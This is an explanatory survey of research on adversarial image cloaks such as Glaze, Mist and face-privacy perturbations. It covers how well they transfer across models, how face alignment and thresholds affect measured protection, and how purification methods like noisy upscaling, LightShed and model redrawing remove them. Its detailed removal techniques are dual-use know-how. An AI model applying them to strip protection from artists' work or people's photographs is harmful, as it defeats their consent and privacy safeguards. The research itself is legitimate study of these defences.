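In an early test on art, Glaze's cloaks remained effective against a model with a different feature extractor. Shan and colleagues computed the cloaks on two extractors with a VQ-VAE design, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, whose extractor has an autoencoder-KL design, on the cloaked art. Artists judged the protection successful in more than 90.2% of cases, compared with 93.3% when the extractors matched. Protection was slightly better when the two extractors had been trained on the same image collection. The drop may have been small because even a partial shift in features can spoil an imitation.

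Shan and colleagues then uploaded art by four living artists and 19 historical ones to scenario.gg, a commercial service that learned a style from a few examples. Artists rated the protection successful in about 92% of cases with Glaze and 6% to 7% without it. The researchers didn't know which model the service used. But their paper lists the service among the products of Stable Diffusion's success, so the surrogate may have closely matched the service's model.

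In a more recent comparison, Park and colleagues computed face cloaks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then personalised three versions of the generator on the cloaked photographs of ten people. The table gives their face score, which is lower when fewer generated pictures show a recognisable likeness. The score for uncloaked photographs differs between generators, so each figure is best compared with the first row of its own column.

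| Cloak | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.191 | 0.687 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| AdvDM | 0.343 | 0.367 | 0.696 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.461 |

On version 2.1, PhotoGuard and PDM cut the score by about the same proportion as on the model they were computed for. On SDXL, PhotoGuard, Anti-DreamBooth, AdvDM and two other older methods gave no protection. PDM still cut the score by 30%, compared with 83% on the other two versions. Park and colleagues explain that SDXL replaces the image encoder, the text encoders and the denoiser, so little remains of what the cloak was computed to disrupt.

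Other studies also found that cloaks transfer between the early versions. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* computed cloaks on each of versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, and they worked on all three. *Location Matters* (2026) computed face cloaks on the encoder of version 2.1 and reports that they also worked on other generators and with other personalisation methods.

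The objective used to compute a cloak can somewhat affect how well it transfers. *StyleGuard* (2025) reports better transfer between Stable Diffusion versions than Anti-DreamBooth. It attributes this to an extra term in the objective that disturbs broad features of style, which depend less on a particular model's weights than the denoiser's error does.

### Generators built on transformers

*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) applied cloaks computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3, and all the methods tended to do worse than on the older design. The h-space study had found visible damage to faces and artistic structure in a preliminary trial of the same kind, so cloaks can keep some effect when the model's design changes.

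Part of the difficulty is that newer editors use the supplied photograph differently. *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) studied two of them, FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit. For each piece of the new picture, attention divides a total weight of 1 among the instruction, the supplied photograph and the rest of the new picture. A cloak computed on an older generator was not optimised to change this division.

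When DeContext lowers the weight on the photograph, that weight moves to the instruction and the new picture, so the editor can still carry out the request. Abdel Magid and colleagues instead increased the weight on the photograph in the first few layers, which makes the editor copy the photograph rather than change it. Averaged over their tests, 81.4% of edits succeeded on uncloaked pictures, 43.0% with DeContext and 24.0% with their own cloak. Cloaks can therefore work on transformer editors when they are computed with access to those editors.

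In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested cloaks on a model that did not match the surrogate. They used six methods to compute cloaks on the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that redraws part of a picture, with changes of up to 16/255, and compared 2,100 edits of cloaked pictures with the same edits of the originals. The average LPIPS between the two sets ranged by method from 0.49 to 0.58 on version 1.5 and from 0.49 to 0.56 on version 2.0. Compressing an uncloaked picture as a JPEG gave only 0.18 and 0.19, so the cloaks still had a large effect on version 2.0.

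Zhao and colleagues gave pictures with these cloaks to Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and all five edited them about as well as uncloaked ones. They give a few examples without scores, so this doesn't establish a failure rate. In measured tests, they recomputed three of the cloaks on Step1X-Edit, and its edits were badly distorted. These differed from the edits of the original pictures by an average LPIPS of 0.34 to 0.42.

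## How much protection survives a working face-recognition system?

A cloak can work in the laboratory on a recogniser it wasn't computed for and still fail in use, because a working system detects, aligns and crops the face before it runs the recogniser. Most published tests skip some of these steps. Adding them can remove more than half of a cloak's measured protection, although including the same steps when computing the cloak recovers much of the loss.

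### What happens before recognition

A detector finds the face and locates five landmarks: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. A template fixes where each landmark should be in a square of 112 by 112 pixels. The system looks for the scale s, rotation R and shift t that bring the landmarks pᵢ closest to their template positions qᵢ:

minimise the sum over i of ‖s · R · pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖².

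The template places the eyes about 35 pixels apart. If they are 62 pixels apart in the photograph, the scale factor s is about 0.57. The system transforms the photograph this way, cuts out the square and runs the recogniser on it. It reports a match if the cosine similarity between the resulting feature vector and a stored one reaches a threshold.

Researchers often shrink the whole photograph to 112 by 112 pixels instead. This scales a 256-pixel-wide portrait by 0.44 and leaves the same eyes only 27 pixels apart.

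Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how thirteen methods published between 2021 and 2026 prepared pictures for testing. Seven shrank the whole photograph, four cropped it to the detector's box without aligning the face, and one didn't document the step. Only TIP-IM, from 2021, detected and aligned faces. Three of the thirteen released no evaluation script, so the evidence for those is weaker. LowKey, also from 2021, included alignment too, but it isn't in the count because its source code wasn't released.

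These differences make published results hard to compare. Two papers tested the same synthetic make-up method, AMT-GAN, on the same photo collection with the same stated thresholds, but for one recogniser they reported success rates of 77.0% and 53.3%.

### The same cloaked files, scored both ways

Parlayıcı and colleagues cloaked 1,000 portraits and scored each finished file twice, once after shrinking the whole photograph and once after aligning and cropping the face. As in their transfer tests, they computed each cloak on three recognisers and used a fourth to compare the cloaked portrait with the original. They set a separate match threshold for each method of preparation.

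| Cloak | Whole photograph shrunk | Face aligned and cropped |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Even-budget method (300 portraits) | 89.7% | 72.5% |
| Allocation method | 92.9% | 86.0% |

MI-FGSM, the momentum method, changes each colour value by at most 16/255 here. The allocation method, from the researchers' own earlier work, uses a network to decide how much each pixel may change, up to about 26/255, and concentrates the change on the face. Its cloaks are also much less visible, with an average LPIPS of 0.112 compared with 0.318 for MI-FGSM.

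The effect of alignment differed widely between recognisers, which the averages don't show. MI-FGSM lost 53.4 percentage points on IR152, a 152-layer network, but only 2.7 on FaceNet. The allocation method did slightly better on MobileFace after alignment than before.

How much protection MI-FGSM loses also depends on how images are prepared for the surrogate models. In the main test, one surrogate received colour values scaled differently from those it was trained on. Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the scaling and recomputed the cloaks for 300 portraits. With the new cloaks, protection fell from 60.2% to 38.3%, a relative loss of 36%, compared with 56% in the main test.

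The loss also depends on the perturbation budget. Alignment lowered MI-FGSM's protection rate by 2.7 points at 8/255, 22.2 at 16/255 and 5.2 at 32/255, although the average similarity to the original changed by about the same amount each time. A cloak that protects almost nobody has little protection to lose, and a very strong one can weaken and still keep similarity below the threshold. A small drop in the protection rate therefore doesn't show that alignment left the cloak's effect unchanged.

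Shrinking the whole photograph can also make a method look too weak. TIP-IM computes its cloak on the aligned face and pastes it back into the photograph. In the study's version, protection was 17.8% on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned faces. TIP-IM would have ranked last of four methods by a wide margin on whole photographs, but its result on aligned faces was among those of the other three.

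### Why resampling matters more than cropping

To find the cause, Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps one at a time and measured the percentage-point change in protection after each.

| Cloak | Cropping | Resampling | Rotation | Shifted landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | −4.7 | −26.6 | −1.5 | +1.8 |
| Even-budget method | −3.6 | −17.8 | −0.3 | +4.4 |
| Allocation method | −0.4 | −9.5 | −0.4 | +3.8 |

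Cropping matters little because the aligned square still covers 61% of the area of these portraits, including the face. The allocation method puts 97% of its squared pixel change inside that square. The last column is positive because the cloak moves the detector's landmarks by about 2.6 pixels, so the system aligns the face slightly wrongly, which makes it harder to recognise.

Most of the damage to a cloak comes from resampling, which computes a new grid of pixels from the old one.

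When a program shrinks an image, a small shift in where the new pixels fall can reverse a fine-grained cloak. Suppose a cloak changes the pixels in a row alternately by +8 and −8, and the program keeps every second pixel. The shrunken row contains only +8 changes. If the program starts one pixel later, the row contains only −8 changes. A coarser pattern, with eight pixels at +8 followed by eight at −8, gives the same result from either starting point.

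Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this by moving the sampling positions by half a pixel of the shrunken picture, leaving the scale and crop unchanged. MI-FGSM's protection fell from 66.0% to 10.5% on IR152, and from 47.5% to 3.0% and 57.5% to 5.5% on two other recognisers. The allocation method never lost more than 3.5 percentage points.

FaceNet was the exception, as MI-FGSM's protection fell only from 47.5% to 36.5%. FaceNet takes images of 160 by 160 pixels, while the surrogates take 112 by 112, so the cloak already had to work at a different resolution.

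This also helps explain why rotation adds so little in the table. When the picture was only rotated by one degree, MI-FGSM lost 31.5 to 36 points on the three recognisers other than FaceNet, because rotation also moves the sampling positions. In the step-by-step test, the new grid had already caused most of that loss.

The second cause is scale. The aligned face is about 1.28 times as large as the face in the shrunken photograph, so a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels in the original repeats every 7 pixels in the shrunken photograph and every 9 after alignment. Scale is what weakens the allocation method. On IR152, the method protected 95.3% of portraits when the aligned face was the same size as in the shrunken photograph, 71.0% when it was 1.28 times as large and 52.3% when it was 1.47 times as large. On FaceNet, protection barely changed.

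Coarser patterns are less sensitive to small shifts in the pixel grid. When Parlayıcı and colleagues computed MI-FGSM's cloak at 128 by 128 pixels and enlarged it to fit the portrait, a half-pixel shift reduced protection by 4.5 points instead of 30, with no loss of protection on whole photographs. Alignment still reduced protection by about 8 points. Concentrating the change on the face was a separate improvement, but it doubled the largest pixel changes.

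Cropping matters much more when the face is small. *Unlearnable Faces* tested noise designed to make photographs useless for training, using faces pasted into larger scenes. A recogniser trained on unprotected faces identified 72.8% of new pictures correctly. Ordinary protective noise spread over the whole scene reduced this only to 70.1%. Confining the noise to the face reduced it to 37.0%, and also accounting for the crop and resize when computing the noise reduced it to 6.8%. Unlearnable noise works differently from a cloak, but the same crop would discard most of a cloak spread across a group photograph.

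### Changing the face detector

Systems also differ in how they find faces. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested seven detectors on 3,000 pictures of 300 celebrities. They computed the cloaks on the same recogniser they tested, so only the preprocessing differed.

Croft and colleagues found that nearly every cloak worked when the cloaking tool and the recognition system used the same face detector. But when they computed LowKey cloaks on crops from the CenterFace detector and the system used OpenCV's, the success rate fell from 100% to 22%. Changing the method for shrinking the image usually made little difference. They then computed each cloak over a random mixture of detectors and resizing methods. For LowKey cloaks computed with a third detector, this raised the success rate against OpenCV's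 detector from 66% to 90%.

Alignment seems to remove most of this variation because it moves the landmarks to the same template whichever detector finds them. Croft and colleagues didn't test alignment, but when Parlayıcı and colleagues switched detectors after computing the cloaks, protection on aligned faces changed by less than two points.

On one modern recogniser, MI-FGSM protected 74.7% of portraits on whole photographs, 20.0% on aligned faces and only 10.0% on unaligned crops. Parlayıcı and colleagues had expected the result for unaligned crops to fall between the other two.

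### Thresholds that don't fit the test

Researchers usually choose a threshold by its false-accept rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system would wrongly match. Photographs of 500 different people form 124,750 pairs, so for a rate of 1%, about 1,247 pairs must score above the threshold.

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, one for each recogniser, with a stated false-accept rate of 1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced the thresholds to code from July 2021 and found no paper that explains where they came from. On aligned faces, the actual rates are 0.8% to 2.0%, reasonably close to the stated one. On whole photographs, they are 2.3% to 5.4%. Portraits of different people often have similar framing and backgrounds, which makes their feature vectors more alike, so whole photographs need a higher threshold.

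A similarity threshold that is too low makes dodging look less effective than it is, and impersonation more effective. For MobileFace, the inherited threshold is 0.302, but whole photographs need 0.402. If a cloaked portrait of Alice has a similarity of 0.35 to her original, the system recognises her at the old threshold but not at the corrected one, so the cloak fails at the first and succeeds at the second. If the cloak is instead meant to make her pass for Bob, and the portrait has a similarity of 0.35 to his picture, it succeeds at the old threshold and fails at the corrected one.

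The old thresholds had understated MI-FGSM's success on whole photographs, so correcting them increased its measured loss after alignment from 19.3 to 30.5 points. In impersonation tests on whole photographs, the correction lowered the success of two make-up methods, AMT-GAN from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM from 31.6% to 14.7%.

With the corrected thresholds, alignment made no clear difference to AMT-GAN and slightly improved DiffAM's result, so the evidence that alignment weakens cloaks concerns only dodging. The DiffAM figures also need caution, because the DiffAM paper reports 75.8%, while Parlayıcı and colleagues got 31.6% and could explain only a small part of the gap.

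### Computing the cloak through alignment

The remedy is to include alignment in the search, without otherwise changing the cloaking method. The program evaluates Φ(A(x + δ)) instead of Φ(resize(x + δ)), where A rotates, scales and crops the face. Each pixel of the crop is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the photograph, so the program can pass the gradient back through A and adjust the original photograph.

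Parlayıcı and colleagues added two kinds of randomness. They moved the landmarks slightly at each step, because different detectors place them a few pixels apart. They also used the aligned face about half the time and the shrunken photograph otherwise, so that the cloak would work with either.

On aligned faces, protection rose from 24.4% to 74.6% for MI-FGSM and from 86.0% to 98.2% for the allocation method. Randomly varying the scale, without using landmarks, gave about half of the allocation method's gain. The average LPIPS fell slightly for both methods, so the improvement didn't come from a more visible cloak. But MI-FGSM's average was still 0.297, well above the 0.2 that the Glaze paper calls clearly visible.

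The remedy also worked on the three modern recognisers from the transfer tests, raising average protection on aligned faces from 1.9% to 47.3% for MI-FGSM and from 35.1% to 83.9% for the allocation method. Newer surrogates can help further. In a test with 300 portraits, adding one modern recogniser to the four older surrogates raised the improved MI-FGSM's protection on another modern recogniser from 60.3% to 86.0%.

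Parlayıcı and colleagues then submitted about 100 cloaked portraits to two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon Rekognition. The table's first two columns give laboratory results for the same portraits on IR152, and the last two show how often each service failed to match a cloaked portrait with its original.

| Cloak | IR152, whole photograph | IR152, aligned | Face++ | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
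| MI-FGSM | 72% | 13% | 13.1% | 8% |
| MI-FGSM through alignment | 76% | 65% | 56.6% | 54% |
| Allocation method | 100% | 72% | 61.6% | 18% |
| Allocation through alignment | 99% | 99% | 88.9% | 74% |

The aligned test predicted the commercial results much better than the whole-photograph test did. It still overestimated the protection against Rekognition, which may differ from IR152 in many other ways.

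The Rekognition column uses Amazon's documented match threshold of 80 out of 100. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested 300 pairs of different people, and none scored above 10. An operator could therefore lower the threshold to 10 without falsely matching any of those pairs, and the two improved cloaks would then protect only 9% and 21% of the portraits.

### Matching against other photographs of the person

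All these tests compare a cloaked portrait with its own original. Other photographs of the same person, with a different pose, expression or lighting, are harder to match even without a cloak. Croft and colleagues found that, for one mismatched pair of detectors, LowKey pictures had an average similarity of 0.56 to their originals and 0.33 to nine other photographs of the same person.

Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated their test on 142 celebrities, using up to nine other photographs of each. A cloak counted as successful only if the cloaked image matched none of these photographs. More stored photographs give a stranger more chances to match one by accident, so they raised the threshold to keep the false-accept rate the same. The table shows protection on aligned faces at two false-accept rates.

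| Cloak | Own original, 1% | Other photographs, 1% | Other photographs, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 37.2% | 64.6% | 42.8% |
| MI-FGSM through alignment | 88.7% | 97.2% | 86.8% |
| Allocation method | 90.0% | 96.0% | 87.1% |
| Allocation through alignment | 99.2% | 99.8% | 98.9% |

At the same false-accept rate, all four cloaks protected more people against other photographs than against the original. The cloaks may not account for the whole difference, because even an uncloaked photograph may fail to match a different one, though it always matches itself. Protection is lower in the last column, which is closer to the situation of an investigator willing to check many wrong suggestions by hand. MI-FGSM still lost protection when the system aligned the faces, by 27.5 points at the 1% rate and 34.3 at the 10% rate.

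This test checks whether a photograph matches one known person. A face-search service instead ranks everyone in a large collection, so protection also depends on how far down the list the searcher looks. The 86.8% average that Yahn and colleagues reported for FaceCloak on ordinary people's photographs counts only the closest stored picture. It drops to 81.0% when the five closest pictures are counted.

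A low match rate after cloaking is weak evidence of protection if the recogniser already missed half the pictures without cloaks. Wang and colleagues searched for celebrities with ten public recognisers before applying any protection. On average, between 49% and 97% of the top results showed the right person, depending on the recogniser.

A picture cloaked to imitate a chosen person may still match its owner, which is a particular problem when the system returns a ranked list. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found that most pictures that passed for someone else on an unfamiliar recogniser still matched their owner. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* points out that a searcher can then find the owner by checking the top two names.

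## Can a cloak be removed by cleaning the image?

Cleaning usually removes enough of a cloak to make the picture useful again. Blurring and compression remove part of a typical cloak. Redrawing the picture with a generative model removes much more, and leaves some cloaks with almost no measurable effect. Cleaning rarely restores the exact original, but copying a style or editing a photograph doesn't require it.

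### Blur, noise and compression

Blurring mainly weakens high-frequency cloaks, which alternate from pixel to pixel. JPEG compression represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually in larger steps for the finer ones. If the step for one pattern is 20 and a cloak raises its strength from 43 to 47, both values round to 40, so compression removes that part of the cloak. But if the cloak raises the strength from 49 to 51, the rounded value goes from 40 to 60, so compression turns a change of 2 into a change of 20. In photographs, most fine patterns have strengths close to zero, so small changes to them usually round away.

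Adding only random noise as strong as the cloak would leave almost the whole shift in place, because the noise's effects mostly cancel out in the weighted sum of 37,632 colour values.

Shan and colleagues reported that this kind of processing did not defeat Fawkes. Processing strong enough to damage the cloak also destroys detail that the tracker's system needs, so the system gets worse at recognising everyone. The blur test on LowKey fits this account, since even cloaks computed without allowing for blur prevented most matches.

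Someone copying an artist can also try to repair the damage afterwards. The Glaze researchers tested this by compressing cloaked art and running it through an upscaler, a generator that enlarges a picture and fills in detail. *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness* (Nasyrov, Bach and Laube, 2025) gives Glaze's reported success rate as above 85%, even against countermeasures.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, explain why the restoration test made Glaze look more effective than it is. The upscaler magnified the compression artefacts instead of removing them, so the copier was learning from damaged pictures. The upscaler's developers had trained it on pictures with random noise, which it handles far better than compression. When Hönig and colleagues replaced the compression with noise, the same upscaler removed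 much of the protection and left no visible artefacts.

A cloaked picture may also go through some of this processing when nobody is attacking it. Nasyrov and colleagues cite earlier work finding that nine out of ten social media platforms compress uploads as JPEGs, and many also shrink large pictures. They tested how this affects Glaze 2.1 at its strongest setting. For each of four historical artists (Van Gogh, Dürer, Rousseau and Mucha), they personalised Stable Diffusion 1.5 on five versions of the same 20 pictures. They showed 90 people three generated pictures per version and asked them to select all that best represented the artist's style.

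| Pictures used for training | Generated pictures selected |
|---|---|
| Uncloaked | 57.4% |
| Cloaked with Glaze 2.1 | 26.5% |
| Cloaked, then blurred and sharpened | 38.2% |
| Cloaked, then shrunk | 42.8% |
| Cloaked, then compressed as on Instagram | 45.5% |

Compression reversed about three fifths of the cloak's effect, but that figure probably overstates how much it weakens Glaze. When a model's output varied in quality, Nasyrov and colleagues generated up to 25 pictures per prompt and chose the best three by hand. A real copier would do the same, but the model trained on uncloaked art rarely needed such selection. For Van Gogh, people selected 68.5% of the pictures from the model trained on compressed cloaked art and only 54.4% of those from the model trained on uncloaked art. Removing the cloak can't explain why the first model did better than one trained on art that was never cloaked,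 so with only three pictures per model, the choice of pictures must affect the results a good deal.

### How diffusion purification works

Diffusion purification starts by adding random noise to the cloaked picture. A diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures then removes the noise step by step, filling in what such pictures usually contain. *NADD* (2026) credits two research groups with introducing the idea at about the same time. DiffPure, from 2022, is the version that most cloaking papers test.

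The cloak disappears in the second stage, because the denoiser has learned to rebuild ordinary pictures and not cloaks. The usual explanation, that the noise drowns the cloak, is incomplete. Even if the noise is ten times as strong as the cloak at every pixel, it mostly cancels out in the weighted sum and the cloak doesn't, so the cloak still shifts the sum about 19 times as far as the noise does. Since removal depends on what the denoiser has learned, a cloak computed with the denoiser in mind might survive.

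Too little noise leaves some of the cloak in place, but too much makes the denoiser fill in parts of the picture with invented detail. *NADD* illustrates the danger of too much noise with data that fall into two clusters. Enough noise can move a point from one cluster into the space between them, and the denoiser may then return it to the wrong cluster. For a portrait, the equivalent would be a clean, natural-looking picture of a slightly different person.

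Two later methods try to lose less of the picture. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, describe both. GrIDPure divides the picture into overlapping tiles, cleans each with a small amount of noise, and averages the results where tiles overlap. IMPRESS adds no noise. It relies on the fact that a generator's encoder E and decoder D reproduce an ordinary picture well but a cloaked one badly. It searches for a picture x′ that makes both of these small:

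‖x′ − D(E(x′))‖ and d(x′, x̃).

The first term favors an image that changes little when encoded and decoded, and the second keeps it close to the cloaked image. Xu and colleagues found that the latent of a cloaked image doesn't accurately represent that image, let alone the original. Their method repairs the latent directly, first removing fine noise and then restoring the coarse content. They report that it outperforms DiffPure, GrIDPure and IMPRESS.

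IMPRESS has a mixed record. Zhao and colleagues tested it on six cloaks, cleaning the cloaked pictures before editing them. For five of the six, cleaning left the edited pictures slightly further from edits of the originals than they were without cleaning.

### A test on ten artists

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on five historical and five contemporary artists. They cloaked 18 pictures by each artist at the strongest settings, then cleaned them in four ways: by adding noise, with DiffPure, by adding noise and then upscaling ("noisy upscaling"), and with an extended version of IMPRESS. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the cleaned pictures and, separately, on the cloaked pictures without cleaning.

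They then generated pictures for ten prompts per artist and recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw two pictures made from the same prompt, one from a model trained on the cloaked art and one from a model trained on the artist's uncloaked art. Five people judged each pair for quality, and five judged it for style.

The success rate is the share of votes for the imitation made from cloaked art. With ten prompts and five voters, each artist gets 50 votes per question, so 20 votes for the cloaked side is a rate of 40%. A rate of 50% means that people had no preference and the cloak made no difference, not that half the imitations succeeded. A perfect cloak would give a rate near 0%, because the imitation made from cloaked art would always look worse.

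Noisy upscaling had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. It worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). This answers the Glaze researchers' objection that IMPRESS had little effect for artists whose work the generator didn't already know.

A copier can also try all four methods and keep the best picture for each prompt. This raised the rate to 50% or more for most artists, even with Glaze. The comparison favours the copier because it sets the best of four pictures against a single picture made from uncloaked art, but a real copier could also choose the best of four.

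Glaze also did badly without any cleaning. The success rate was 30%, meaning that voters preferred the imitation of cloaked art to the imitation of uncloaked art 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze study implied a rate of at most 10%. A voter should prefer the imitation of cloaked art only if it succeeds or the imitation of uncloaked art fails, and in that study these happened 6% and 4% of the time. They attribute the difference to their fine-tuning script, a popular public one that they had not adapted to defeat Glaze, and artists can't control which script a copier uses.

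The voters were not professional artists, who may notice faults that others miss. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists, but most they asked were reluctant to help show the limits of protective tools. They argue that ordinary viewers' judgments still matter because those viewers are potential customers. The success rate is also relative, which is a more serious limit. For some artists, the generator imitated even the uncloaked work poorly, and a preference between two poor imitations is weak evidence of how well the cloak protects.

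The Glaze team tested noisy upscaling, first with their own implementation and then with code from Hönig and colleagues. They confirmed a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. They also argued that the method often lowers image quality a lot. The noise forces the upscaler to replace many of the artist's pixels with guesses, so removing more of the cloak also removes more of the style. They think the quality loss is worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast art, which leaves flat, smooth styles such as cartoons the most exposed.

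Glaze's developers responded with Glaze 2.1, which was meant to resist noisy upscaling. They published sample pictures showing stronger protection than before, but no success rates, and acknowledged that the effect varies a lot between styles and artists. Hönig and colleagues had found version 2.0 no better than its predecessor against their methods. They note that version 2.1 does not protect art already posted with an older cloak, because a copier may have saved it.

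The social media test by Nasyrov and colleagues does include ratings for version 2.1, and it complicates the team's account of which styles are at risk. In that test, Van Gogh's thick, textured paint was especially vulnerable to compression, while detailed line work held up better. But compression and noisy upscaling damage pictures differently, and four artists are too few to settle which styles are safer.

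### Learning a tool's pattern from examples

A purifier can also target one tool. Glaze and Nightshade are free to download, so anyone can cloak thousands of pictures with them and compare each one with its original. *LightShed* learns from such pairs what a tool's cloaks look like.

Martin and colleagues describe how it works. A neural network receives a picture, suppresses the content, and outputs an estimate of the cloak, δ̂. For an uncloaked picture the estimate should be almost blank. LightShed measures its entropy, which is zero if every point has the same value and rises as the values spread out. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as cloaked and subtracts the estimate:

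x_clean = x̃ − δ̂

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) report that their tool, LightShed, flagged 99.98% of images cloaked with Nightshade and no uncloaked images. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, calls this 99.98% accuracy, but the figure is a detection rate and doesn't measure how much of the cloak LightShed removed. Foerster and colleagues say that removal was also effective, and that a single model can recognise cloaks from several tools.

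A network can learn to predict cloaks even though they are computed separately for each picture. To find out why, Martin and colleagues compared pictures before and after Glaze and Nightshade. They found that both tools concentrate their changes along the directions in which the picture already has strong patterns, such as its dominant edges, and that the changes stay closely tied to the content. If the same kind of content always receives the same kind of change, a network can learn the relationship and apply it to a new picture. Using both tools on one picture made the pattern easier to detect, so an artist who adds a second cloak for safety may make the first one more conspicuous.

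LightShed did less well in a test by other researchers. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, cloaked cat photographs with Mist and cleaned them with the LightShed model released for Mist. They taught a generator the concept from the cleaned photographs and showed people its pictures beside pictures generated after learning from uncloaked photographs. People preferred the pictures based on uncloaked photographs in more than 85% of pairs, on every measure.

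Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed failed to remove Mist. But people showed no significant preference between the uncloaked pictures and those learned from uncleaned Mist photographs. Mist may therefore have had little effect in this test, in which case LightShed's poor score could come from damage LightShed itself caused. With only 15 participants and about 20 pairs per method, the study could also have missed a real effect of Mist.

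### Redrawing the picture with another model

Since 2025, people have been able to remove a cloak without a special program. Pleimling and colleagues gave protected pictures to general image-to-image models, which redraw a picture according to a written instruction, and asked them to remove the noise. They used four public models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, none of which had any information about the protection.

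Pleimling and colleagues tested six protections, of which four were watermarks or similar tracing marks and two were cloaks in the ordinary sense. One of the cloaks, UnGANable, protects faces from a kind of editing in which a program finds the code that a generator would use to redraw the face, then alters that code. They kept only the faces that UnGANable had protected successfully, so without cleaning, none of the redrawn faces matched the right person. The match rate rose to 48% after DiffPure, 63% after simple smoothing and 78% after Stable Diffusion 3. Since simple smoothing worked on most of the faces, these rates reflect the weakness of this cloak as much as the strength of the newer models.

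The second cloak was Mist, applied to 19 Van Gogh paintings. Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on them and used CLIP to classify the style of each generated picture. Van Gogh's style was among CLIP's top three predictions for 1.3% of the pictures without cleaning, 48.2% after a specialised removal method and 74.6% after FLUX, a general model. Even after FLUX, it was the top prediction for only 4.1%. Without a score for the uncloaked paintings, it's hard to tell how much of the style came back.

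Cat photographs cleaned with GPT-4o were more useful to a copier than the uncloaked originals. In more than 80% of pairs, people judged pictures from a model trained on the cleaned photographs to be more fitting and realistic than pictures from one trained on the originals. GPT-4o redraws a picture so thoroughly that it can correct ordinary flaws as well as remove the cloak. This helps someone who wants a typical cat, but it is less useful for copying an artist's brushwork because the redrawn strokes are GPT-4o's.

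Zhao and colleagues asked why such models work so well. A classifier that the cloak fails to transfer to gives the right answer, but a generator redraws the picture without the cloak. Every other model can then use the redrawn picture, including the one the cloak was computed for. Poor transfer is therefore a bigger problem for cloaks here than in face recognition.

EditorClean is a purifier built on a version of FLUX, which has a different design from the Stable Diffusion model that the cloaks targeted. Its training data consisted of about 2,000 public pictures with random noise added and, unlike LightShed's, included no cloaked pictures.

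Zhao and colleagues tested it on style copying. They cloaked works by three artists with pixel changes of up to 8/255, taught Stable Diffusion each style by textual inversion, and had CLIP classify 100 generated pictures per artist. The table shows how often CLIP identified the right style.

| Cloak | No cleaning | JPEG | GrIDPure | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 100% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
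| PhotoGuard | 12.3% | 92.3% | 88.3% | 97.7% |
| Mist | 0.7% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 99.3% |
| AdvDM | 9.0% | 66.0% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| SDS | 16.7% | 64.7% | 76.7% | 99.7% |

SDS is a cloak that attacks the denoiser using an approximation that takes less compute than AdvDM's. JPEG compression alone undid most of the protection from PhotoGuard and Mist, as measured by CLIP's classification by genre, which is coarse and may miss faults an artist would see.

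The results for editing are harder to interpret because cleaning changes even an uncloaked picture. Zhao and colleagues compared edits of cleaned pictures with edits of the untouched originals. After EditorClean, the average LPIPS between the two was 0.258 for uncloaked pictures and 0.255 to 0.267, depending on the cloak, for pictures cloaked with changes of up to 8/255. The cloak therefore no longer made a noticeable difference, and the remaining gap came from the cleaning. With changes of up to 16/255, more of the cloak's effect remained after EditorClean, and the scores ranged from 0.270 to 0.365.

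GrIDPure's scores on the same measure are much worse, at 0.416 to 0.442 for the stronger cloaks and 0.416 for uncloaked pictures. It seems to remove nearly all of the cloak's effect but also to damage the picture, which matters to someone who wants to edit that particular photograph.

Computing a cloak on a newer editor does not protect it from purification. Zhao and colleagues recomputed three cloaks on Step1X-Edit, and EditorClean still roughly halved the LPIPS between edits of the cloaked and original pictures, to between 0.17 and 0.20. Step1X-Edit and FLUX are both built on transformers, so the purifier had to be a different model from the one the cloak targeted but did not need a different type of architecture.

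### Smoothing the cloak without reversing it

A purifier that undid the cloak exactly would return the original picture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that purifiers rarely do this. They added a different random pattern to each of several copies of a photograph, purified the copies, and recorded how each pixel differed from the purified original.

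At some points the output hardly changed, so the purifier had removed the added pattern. At many more, the output shifted in the same direction whether the pattern had brightened or darkened that point. There, the purifier had smoothed the area, overriding the pattern without restoring the original. At the remaining points, the output still depended on the pattern. These experiments used random patterns on ordinary photographs, so they are indirect evidence about cloaks.

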